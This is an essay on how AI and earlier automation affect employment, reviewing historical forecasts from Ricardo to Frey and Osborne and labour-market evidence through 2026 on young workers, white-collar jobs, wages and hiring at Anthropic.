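Liability and the right to enter a market mostly affect how fast companies adopt a machine, while demand and the share of the job the machine takes over mostly affect how many people keep their jobs. AT&T adopted switching machines slowly, but once it installed them in a city, most young operators there lost their jobs. Programmers adopted AI quickly, but most of their work beyond coding remains.

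Liability can also help automation. Waymo takes responsibility for its cars, so it doesn't need a driver in the seat to take the blame. If the law let a machine sign radiology reports, a company could similarly offer hospitals to pay for every tumour its system missed. Radiology might then change much faster than it has so far.

Five cases can't show which factor matters most, especially since they differ in several ways at once. Mathematics has free entry and low stakes, but its results are also unusually easy to check. There is no equivalent of a proof checker for marketing plans, so marketing may change more slowly even though marketers need no licence.

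AGI would remove one of the protections in the table, because it could do all the mental parts of a job. Organisational habits would also change sooner, because companies could save much more by changing them. Demand and the law would remain as protections. Competition pushes companies strongly to change their habits, but it can't open a market that the law has closed, at least until voters or rival countries put pressure on the law.

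Rapid change could even produce new restrictions. Imas told Patel that a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would become a national emergency. He worries more about a gradual change in which people move into worse jobs without causing a crisis. Telephone operators lost their jobs in roughly that way, over about twenty years. If he is right, workers might get more protection in a fast transition than in a slow one.

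### What to watch for

Lightly regulated office work, such as bookkeeping, will provide the most useful evidence over the next few years. If new firms with very few staff take a large part of such a market by 2030, competition is probably stronger than institutional inertia. If established firms buy the same AI and keep both their customers and most of their staff, Narayanan and Kapoor's account will look more plausible. Layoffs at a few big companies would be much weaker evidence, since companies also cut staff when they lose money or borrow too much.

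If software releases still lag behind the amount of code after several more generations of models, the deciding and checking are probably harder to hand over than they look. Robotaxis could show sooner whether regulation delays a machine only until it works properly. Their return to California's freeways within a year would suggest that it does, while a ban that continued after a proven fix would suggest a more lasting obstacle.

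The best single measure may be how many people new firms hire as they grow. Suppose a start-up serves 1,000 customers with ten employees. If it needs a hundred employees to serve 10,000, AI has helped a small team get started without replacing the people a larger business needs. If it needs only fifteen, its older rivals will also have to employ far fewer people, or find customers willing to pay more.

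## Earlier predictions of rapid automation and how they turned out

For two centuries people have predicted that machines would soon leave workers with little to do, yet most adults of working age still have jobs. This record seems to support the claim that AGI will change work less than people expect, but forecasts that failed because the machines couldn't do the work are not evidence of what will happen when machines can.

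### Ricardo's second thoughts

The English economist David Ricardo had long believed that labour-saving machines benefit everybody. In 1821 he added a chapter to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* saying he no longer thought this was true for workers.

His example is a capitalist who pays £13,000 a year in wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead, so he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for the next year's wages. He is as rich as before, but he can employ fewer than half as many people.

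Ricardo thought inventions came gradually, and that cheaper goods would help capitalists save more and eventually hire more people. He gave no date and did not predict mass unemployment. He also pointed out that workers gain when the rich spend their money on servants instead of furniture. Imas similarly hopes that the owners of machines will keep buying human services.

Imas told Patel that Ricardo expected everyone to become unemployed because he hadn't considered that new jobs would appear. That is unfair to Ricardo, who wrote that farm workers replaced by horses might find work in manufacturing or as servants if the farms produced enough extra food.

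Ricardo was also partly right about his own time. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Real wages then grew faster than output per worker for the rest of the century. Ricardo expected investment in machines to create at least some jobs because machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men". AGI that could control robots would remove that reason.

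In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Nassau Senior accepted Ricardo's case in which machines could lower wages generally and added one other, in which a machine uses up more of the things workers need than it produces. Looms don't consume workers' food, but data centres compete with households for land and electricity, so Senior's exception may matter more now than it did then.

### The cybernation scare of the 1960s

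The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) warned President Lyndon Johnson that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, was breaking the link between jobs and incomes. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner. They thought private industry might create few jobs in the coming years and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. They declined to say exactly how fast cybernation would spread, but insisted the problem had already arrived.

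Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, well above the historical average, while unemployment stayed at or above 5.5%. By the committee's count, only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 came from private industry's own efforts. Michael Harrington, another signatory, added in *Statues of Daedalus* (1965) that ten men could now make as many car engine blocks as 400 had ten years earlier. Car makers would have had to sell forty times as many engines to keep all 400 busy.

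Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in the same year. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM. The commission concluded in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed the high unemployment on weak spending.

The commission reasoned that if output per hour rises by 3% a year, the labour force grows by 1.5% and average hours fall by 0.5%, output must grow by 4% to keep unemployment steady. Between 1953 and 1960 American output grew by 2.4% a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5%, helped later by a tax cut, and unemployment fell to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

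Some of the pessimists had used similar arithmetic. Commentary's *Automation and the State* estimated that the economy needed 2.1 million new jobs a year to replace those lost to rising productivity, and another 1.5 million for young people entering the workforce. Only the 1.5 million would raise total employment, which grew by about 1.7 million a year between 1964 and 1969. Unemployment averaged 3.5% in 1969. The committee had also expected little improvement for Black Americans, but the unemployment rate for non-white workers fell from 9.6% to 6.4% over those five years.

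This is an imperfect test because the Vietnam War raised government spending and took young men out of the civilian workforce. The committee had warned that military spending was holding unemployment down. But its forecast of ever faster productivity growth also failed. Productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973, which suggests the machines could do much less than the signatories had assumed.

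The commission's predictions held up well partly because it looked only ten years ahead. It found that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another five to have a large effect. It projected that 88.7 million Americans would have jobs in 1975. The actual figure was about 86 million, during a deep recession.

The commission's remedy for unemployment was more spending, which creates jobs as long as companies must hire people to produce what customers want, as they had to in 1965. If machines could produce the extra goods and services by themselves, the same spending might create hardly any jobs, so the commission's success doesn't show that its remedy would work after AGI.

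### Simon's two forecasts

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". AGIRecord, an archive of AI predictions, quotes the forecast.

According to Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell believed that machines could already think, learn and create. Their programs could prove theorems in logic, and Simon thought that human thinking was also a matter of manipulating symbols. This gave him reason to predict, in 1960, that machines would match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, though he thought eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace.

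Even so, Simon expected people to keep working because of comparative advantage, as Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. If a computer is a hundred times faster than an executive at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling staff complaints, the company should give the investments to the computer and the complaints to the executive.

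Simon held an early version of the claim that AGI will change work much less than expected, and by 1985 most people still had jobs. But the machines he expected hadn't arrived, so his employment forecast came true without testing his explanation. Langlois writes that Simon's 1960 predictions about the division of work "hold up remarkably well", but so far they have done so while people could do many things that computers couldn't do at all.

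Simon also argued with Heilbroner about whether people would run out of things to buy. Simon had predicted that the average American family would have an income of $28,000 in 1966 dollars early in the twenty-first century. According to *Automation Anxiety* (2013), Heilbroner projected that the same growth rate would raise this to $224,000 a century after he was writing, and thought demand would stop growing by then, if not much sooner. Simon (1966) replied that he had "great respect" for people's ability to think up reasonable ways of spending that much.

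Nobody has hit Heilbroner's ceiling yet, but incomes haven't grown as fast as Simon expected either. In 2006 the average family had an income of roughly $12,000 in 1966 dollars, less than half of Simon's figure, and easily found uses for it. AGI might make families rich enough to test whether the ceiling exists, although, as Trammell argues, finding more things to buy doesn't help workers if machines make all of those things.

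### What happened to the horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief argued that a machine could in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions. He therefore expected people to become less important to production, just as horses had on farms, where tractors first reduced and then eliminated their role. American unemployment fell from above 9% in 1983 to about 5% by 1989, but Leontief had set no date for his prediction, so the recovery doesn't refute it.

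The number of horses and mules in the United States rose about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to over 21 million, even as railways spread across the country. Trains took over long journeys, but horses still carted goods to and from stations, and growing trade increased that work. An observer in 1900 could have pointed out that people had worried for sixty years about horses being replaced, and had so far been wrong. Then engines became good enough to pull carts and ploughs as well, and by 1960 only about three million horses and mules were left.

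Barnett fears that people could face the same problem horses did. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs. That wage was too low to pay for their feed, so owners stopped breeding them.

When a coal merchant replaced his horse with a lorry, his customers got the same coal. Replacing a person may be different, as Imas told Patel, because it can lower the value of what the customer gets.

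Horses also have something like a relational sector. People who ride or go to the races want horses no matter how good motorcycles become, and Americans now keep between six and seven million of them, mostly for recreation, showing and racing. That is more than twice as many as in 1960 but less than a third as many as in 1900. Demand for horses for their own sake kept them from disappearing, but it replaced only a fraction of the demand that was lost. If the same happened to workers, Imas would be right that some human work survives, but most people would still be without a job.

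Unlike horses, people can also vote, own machines and learn a new trade. Voting and owning machines could give them an income without work, but learning a new trade helps only while employers still need people in some trades.

### From *The End of Work* to 47%

Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) predicted that computers would create a nearly workerless world over the following decades. Rifkin thought more than 90 million jobs in an American labour force he put at 124 million were potentially vulnerable to machines. In the past, displaced workers had moved from farms to factories and later to services. Rifkin argued that services would not absorb them this time, because computers were automating services too, and that the new knowledge industries would employ only a small elite.

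American employment instead rose by about 12 million in the next five years, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4%. Rifkin was more accurate about factories, which lost roughly a third of their workers between 2000 and 2010, though competition from China caused part of the loss. He was wrong mainly about services. Software in the 1990s could sort records and process payments, but it couldn't look after a toddler or cook a restaurant meal, and richer customers wanted more of both.

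In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to relate those judgments to traits of the occupations, such as how much originality, persuasion or finger dexterity they required. They used the model to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, and classed those above 70% as "high risk".

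Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually disappear. Many people who repeated the 47% left that out.

Later researchers disputed the figure because people with the same job title do different things. In a study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used surveys of what individual workers did and estimated that only 9% of jobs across 21 countries were at high risk. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) estimated 14% across 32 countries. These are also forecasts, so they can't show whether Frey and Osborne were wrong.

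Georgieff and Milanez (2021) provided a better check by tracking employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by 18% in occupations at low risk of automation and by 6% in those at high risk. The risk measures therefore had some power to predict which occupations would grow more slowly, but even the high-risk occupations as a group gained workers. The forecast's two decades run from 2013 to 2033, so it could still prove more accurate.

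If rapid automation does come, it may reach jobs in a different order than Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013. They gave waiters a 94% chance of automation, mathematicians about 5% and writers about 4%. AI has since changed research mathematics within months, while most waiters still serve tables. Frey and Osborne expected jobs that required originality to be safer than routine ones, which was reasonable given what computers could do at the time.

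### Why the forecasts failed

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricardo: machines can harm workers | None | Wages lagged, then recovered | Demand grew, and machines needed workers |
| Triple Revolution: few new private jobs | The "coming years" | Unemployment fell to 3.5% by 1969 | Spending grew, and machines did less than expected |
| Simon: machines able to do any work | 1985 | They were not | Machines couldn't do the work |
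| Leontief: workers will follow horses | None | Still open | Machines couldn't do most of the work |
| Rifkin: a nearly workerless world | The following decades | Employment rose | Machines couldn't do most services, demand for them grew, and new work appeared |
| Frey and Osborne: 47% of jobs at high risk | 2023 to 2033 | Even high-risk jobs grew until 2019 | Machines did only parts of jobs, and adoption was slow |

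The limits of the machines contributed to nearly every failed prediction, and they fully explain why Simon's failed. Failures caused by those limits are the least useful evidence about AGI, which by definition doesn't have them in mental work.

Slow adoption supports the weak claim that changes in work lag behind what machines can do. For example, in 2013 Frey and Osborne gave cashiers a 97% chance of automation. Shops had self-checkout machines well before then, but the United States still employs over three million cashiers, partly because the machines make theft easier and some customers dislike them. This kind of delay can last for decades and still end with most of the jobs gone, as happened at telephone exchanges.

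Growing demand has sometimes saved an occupation even after machines took over most of its work. The economist James Bessen found that nineteenth-century American weaving machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed for a yard of cloth. Cloth became cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that the number of factory weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. But weavers still had to tend the looms. If machines had eliminated the last 2% of the labour too, growing demand for cloth would not have created any weaving jobs.

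Keynes's failed prediction of a fifteen-hour week better supports the view that work will survive, because he was more wrong about what people wanted than about what machines could do. But people could keep earning more only because employers still paid well for their time.

### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020), in the final report of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology task force on the future of work, estimated that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 had not yet been "invented" in 1940. David Autor and his colleagues made this estimate by comparing the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau updates every decade. Their paper *New Frontiers* (2024) gives wind turbine technician, mental-health counsellor and sommelier as examples of new titles.

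This figure may overstate how much work is new, because a new title can describe fairly old work. People were giving troubled neighbours advice long before anyone called it counselling. The figure also doesn't mean that machines destroyed 60% of the jobs of 1940. About 156 million Americans had jobs in 2018, so if 60% of those jobs were new, some 62 million people were still in the older kinds. Only about 48 million Americans had jobs of any kind in 1940, so older kinds of work as a whole employed more people in 2018 than in 1940, even though some occupations, such as farming, shrank enormously.

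The estimate is good evidence that the amount of work is not fixed. It is much weaker evidence about how AGI would affect work, because AGI with capable robots could do the new jobs too, except where customers wanted a person.

Customers might well insist on human counsellors and sommeliers, but probably not on human turbine technicians. The census titles don't separate these two kinds of job, so nobody can yet say how much of the 60% supports Imas's argument.

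New technology can reduce demand for an occupation by automating its tasks, or raise it by making its workers more useful. Autor and his colleagues also found that the first effect grew stronger over the last four decades of their data, while the second did not. New jobs kept appearing, but the record since 1980 is less reassuring than the full record since 1940.

### Forecasters who expected too little of AI

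Unlike Simon, who expected too much of machines, most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

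Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters, but his forecasts were still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 94% by September 2026. The Millennium Prize problems are some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like these was about 2054. Todd put the chance of AI solving one of them by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026.

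These are mostly tests of mathematics and programming, where AI has improved unusually fast, so they may exaggerate how wrong people were about AI in general. The results are still a good reason not to assume that today's forecasts of AGI will fail the way Simon's did. That assumption was reasonable when machines regularly fell short of predictions, but machines now exceed predictions on many measures.

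Even the very fast scenario *AI 2027* was not far off. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a change predicted for 2027 would arrive one or two years late, whereas Simon was wrong by more than forty years.

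Several forecasts about work predicted change sooner than it came. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, along with Hinton's forecast about radiologists and a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025. The one forecast it counts as correct was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The ledger had settled only five forecasts by August 2026 and selects the most prominent ones, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The prediction about code now looks more early than wrong, since AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

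Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Work has changed less than Altman and Hinton expected, but about as much as most forecasters did. Use of AI at work has grown faster than predicted. Most of the forecasters Todd compared himself with expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but their combined revenue had already reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Employers and consumers are paying for AI sooner than expected, though few have yet used it to replace people.

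## What labour markets show up to December 2026

Most forecasters expected AI to have had little effect on total employment by now, and the US totals are consistent with that. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026 and unemployment was 4.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employers had added 29,000 jobs in September, compared with a monthly average of 45,000 over the previous year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). The November fall means little, since the margin of error for a single month is over 100,000, but an average gain of 45,000 over a whole year is weak. Unemployment has probably stayed low partly because an ageing population and lower immigration have limited growth in the workforce.

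Unemployment had earlier risen while output grew strongly, a combination that automation might produce. In *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment*, Jacobs and Krolikowski (2026) found that it fits historical patterns once they allow for the delay between changes in growth and changes in unemployment.

The fall in labour's share of income looks more dramatic. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. This measure excludes self-employed people's earnings, so it is lower than the figure of about 60% that economists often use.

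People who expect the owners of machines to take most of the gains from AI can point to this record, but AI could have helped to cause it without replacing any workers. Companies building data centres pay very large sums to chip makers, whose profits count as income from capital. Gross income also includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, which grows quickly when companies buy many chips that last only a few years. The labour share had also been falling for decades before ChatGPT was released.

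### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals can hide large changes in small groups, so most researchers compare occupations by exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. An occupation can have high exposure even if nobody in it uses AI. In March 2026 Anthropic compared one widely used exposure measure with how people used its model Claude. By that measure, language models could help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office administration, but people used Claude for a much smaller share.

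*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records from ADP, a company that handles pay for other firms. It followed full-time workers at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, and sorted their occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

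Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. This left employment in the more exposed group 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other group. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a relative fall of 16%, but its model adjusted for each firm's overall hiring, which the new estimate does not. By the new method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by about four percentage points over the next eleven months.

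The 19% gap probably overstates how many young people lost out. If two fields each employ 100 young people, and five who would have joined the first join the second instead, the fields employ 95 and 105. That is a gap of nearly 10%, although nobody is out of work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%, so some of the 19% gap may reflect this kind of movement. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%, so young workers did fall behind older ones.

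The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Workers left or lost their jobs less often than before in both groups, and for young workers the drop was no smaller where exposure was highest than where it was lowest. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. Where they mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. As one would roughly expect from an AI that learned mostly from text, young workers also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on practice.

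But much of the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that employ similar shares of graduates. This table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth:

| What the comparison adjusts for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
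| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 points | 5.9 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.1 points |

None of the figures in the last two rows is statistically significant at the 5% level. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons that have little to do with AI. Or AI may be hurting graduates in particular, because universities teach the written knowledge that language models have learned. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

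Some evidence supports the first explanation. Young graduates used to find work faster than people who had only finished high school, but that advantage began to change after 2000, according to research by Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, as described in Business Journal Daily. AI can't have caused a change that began two decades before ChatGPT.

Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. ADP's clients are unusually large firms with unusually exposed staff, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results descriptive and say they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is responsible. Their best argument that AI is partly responsible is the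 link with automation, which weakens steadily with workers' age. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern.

### Longer searches for work

Unemployment can rise even if nobody loses a job more often than before. If a share s of workers leave or lose their jobs each month, and a share f of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

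With a job separation rate (s) of 1% and a job-finding rate (f) of 25%, unemployment is 3.8%. If f falls to 20%, unemployment rises to 4.8%, even with no increase in layoffs.

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find new jobs. Workers in these occupations aren't leaving or losing their jobs any faster.

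AI can't be the only reason hiring has slowed. The Richmond Fed divides workers by how firmly attached they are to the labour market. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of unemployed people finding a job fell by 13 percentage points for the strongly attached and by only 2 points for everyone else, a gap the bank hadn't seen in any previous recession. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found in *Aggregate or Structural?* that the decline was largest for strongly attached workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. But these workers are too few to explain the national decline, and roughly half of it comes from workers in less exposed occupations. Higher interest rates are an obvious candidate for another cause.

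Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect among new graduates in the summer of 2026, where it should be easiest to see. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, and defined recent graduates as people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers.

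Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added people who want a job but aren't actively looking for one, which raised the rate by nearly two points, but still found no significant increase over earlier years. There was some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work. Employers may find it harder to train a beginner who works from home, or may fill those jobs from abroad.

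This seems to conflict with the payroll study, but both could be right. A graduate who hoped to become a financial analyst and now works in a café counts as employed but still adds to the shortfall in exposed occupations. The survey also includes relatively few recent graduates each month, so it could easily miss a moderate rise in their unemployment.

Other researchers have mostly found effects that are small, or large only for the young. The Dallas Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) found that employment fell with exposure only among younger workers, which suggested a slight effect on overall unemployment. In September, the bank's *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026) concluded that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

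In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into these occupations was 14% lower in relative terms, but that result was barely statistically significant. Some of those who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or switched careers.

Layoffs may be rising in one place, California, where many AI companies are based. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) track claims for unemployment benefits there in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Hyman's team that exposed workers with degrees are losing their jobs more often in the state. California's technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of those layoffs might have happened anyway.

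In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers last summer, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while about 9% credited it with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The 3% may be too low, because people often don't know why an employer let them go, and they can't report losing a job that an employer never advertised.

### The missing white-collar jobs

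In November 2026 Axios reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Researchers at the two groups extended the growth of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 in a straight line, which gives about 33.4 million jobs today. The actual number is about 31.9 million.

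These jobs never existed, so most of the "missing" workers didn't lose a job. The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. The shortfall of 1.5 million out of 33.4 million is 4.5%. If other factors, such as retirements or offshoring, have slowed white-collar job growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year since 2019, they would account for the whole gap.

The same report gives a firmer figure, a fall of about 700,000 in white-collar employment since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. It also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI. The timing gives these explanations some support, because the decline began only weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, before most companies could have reorganised work around it.

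They also found that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries where AI is widespread, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This pattern fits the payroll data and is harder to explain by interest rates alone.

### What happened inside Anthropic

If slow reorganisation is holding back AI's effects, those effects should appear first at companies that have already reorganised. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, AI agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person rose in coding, sales and contract processing, and managers began to look for autonomy and judgment more than technical expertise.

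Junior employees' share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an account of Anthropic's internal employment report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

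But Anthropic had tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff also tripled, then for every 100 technical employees it had before, 21 of them junior, it now has 300, 42 of them junior. So it may well employ twice as many junior technical staff as before, even though its next hire is much less likely to be a beginner.

The shift may also have causes other than AI. A company that has become rich and famous can attract experienced engineers who would once have turned it down. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the report's motives and framing, and notes that Anthropic was approaching a stock market listing at the time. Evidence that Anthropic's product does the work of junior staff also helps to advertise it. The managers' answers still make it likely that AI explains part of the change.

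The study also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, which limits what the agents can add. Employees build tools to monitor the agents instead. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of supervisory work, and so far it is keeping people busy at one of the companies that use AI most.

### Pay instead of jobs

If AI makes workers easier to replace, employers could keep them and pay them less. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in occupations where people use Claude heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

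Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse, with changes in young people's employment and little change in base pay. The Apollo effect was also, oddly, largest for service workers, at 24.3%, and absent among top earners. Low-paid workers had won unusually large raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, and those raises were bound to slow. I suspect this explains part of the result.

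A cleaner but older comparison comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time. An office of thirty users would save roughly one person's work, so it might not replace someone who leaves, or everyone might be a little less rushed. However, the workers surveyed were using chatbots, which can do far less than today's agents.

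### When cheaper work creates more work

Much more capable tools could also leave employment steady if people buy more of what the workers produce. Suppose AI takes over nine of the ten equally long tasks in a job, so that the same work needs a tenth of the labour. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. At an elasticity of 1, total spending on the product stays the same when its price falls. Above 1, spending rises. Starting from 100 jobs,

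jobs = 100 × 0.1 × (new price / old price)^(−elasticity)

If the AI costs almost nothing and companies pass all the savings on to customers, the results look like this:

| Elasticity | Jobs left if wages were the whole price | Jobs left if wages were half the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 13 |
| 1 | 100 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 316 | 25 |

In the middle column the price falls by 90%, and jobs more than triple if demand is responsive enough. In the right-hand column the price falls by only 45%, because rent, materials and other costs don't change. Elasticity would then have to be nearly 4 to save all 100 jobs, and few products have demand that responsive. Whether cheaper software or legal advice creates plenty of work therefore depends partly on how much of the customer's bill was wages.

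Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Dario Amodei described the hopeful case, in which AI does 90% of a job and the remaining 10% expands until it is all that people do, making them about ten times as productive. But a month later he suggested that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

According to EconoTimes, the consultancy PwC found that the firms most exposed to AI employed 52% more people in 2025 than in 2018, while the least exposed employed 36% more. This is weak evidence that AI increased demand for workers, because PwC left out firms that had closed, and many exposed firms were technology companies that grew quickly before ChatGPT existed.

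AI's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes, as well as how many. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that removing the easy tasks makes a job more specialised. Fewer people can then do it, so pay rises and employment falls. Removing the expert tasks lets more people qualify, so pay falls but employment can rise. Something like this happened to taxi driving when satellite navigation meant drivers no longer had to memorise the streets. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in four decades of American data.

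The payroll data look more like the first case. Junior staff often do the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and if AI does those, employers will want people who can already do the rest. This could help experienced workers for a while. But a firm that stops training beginners may run short of experts in ten years, unless AI can do the experts' tasks too by then.

### Three explanations and what they predict

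People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about why AI's effects have been so small. Buyers may want people to do the work, companies may be slow to adopt AI, or AI may only recently have become good enough.

Lasting demand for people probably explains the least so far. It could help explain why therapists and teachers still have jobs, but employment has also held up in occupations where customers mostly want the result. If this explanation matters, companies that use AI heavily should by 2028 have cut back-office staff much more than customer-facing staff whose jobs are equally exposed to AI. If both groups shrink at the same rate, Imas's argument will look much weaker.

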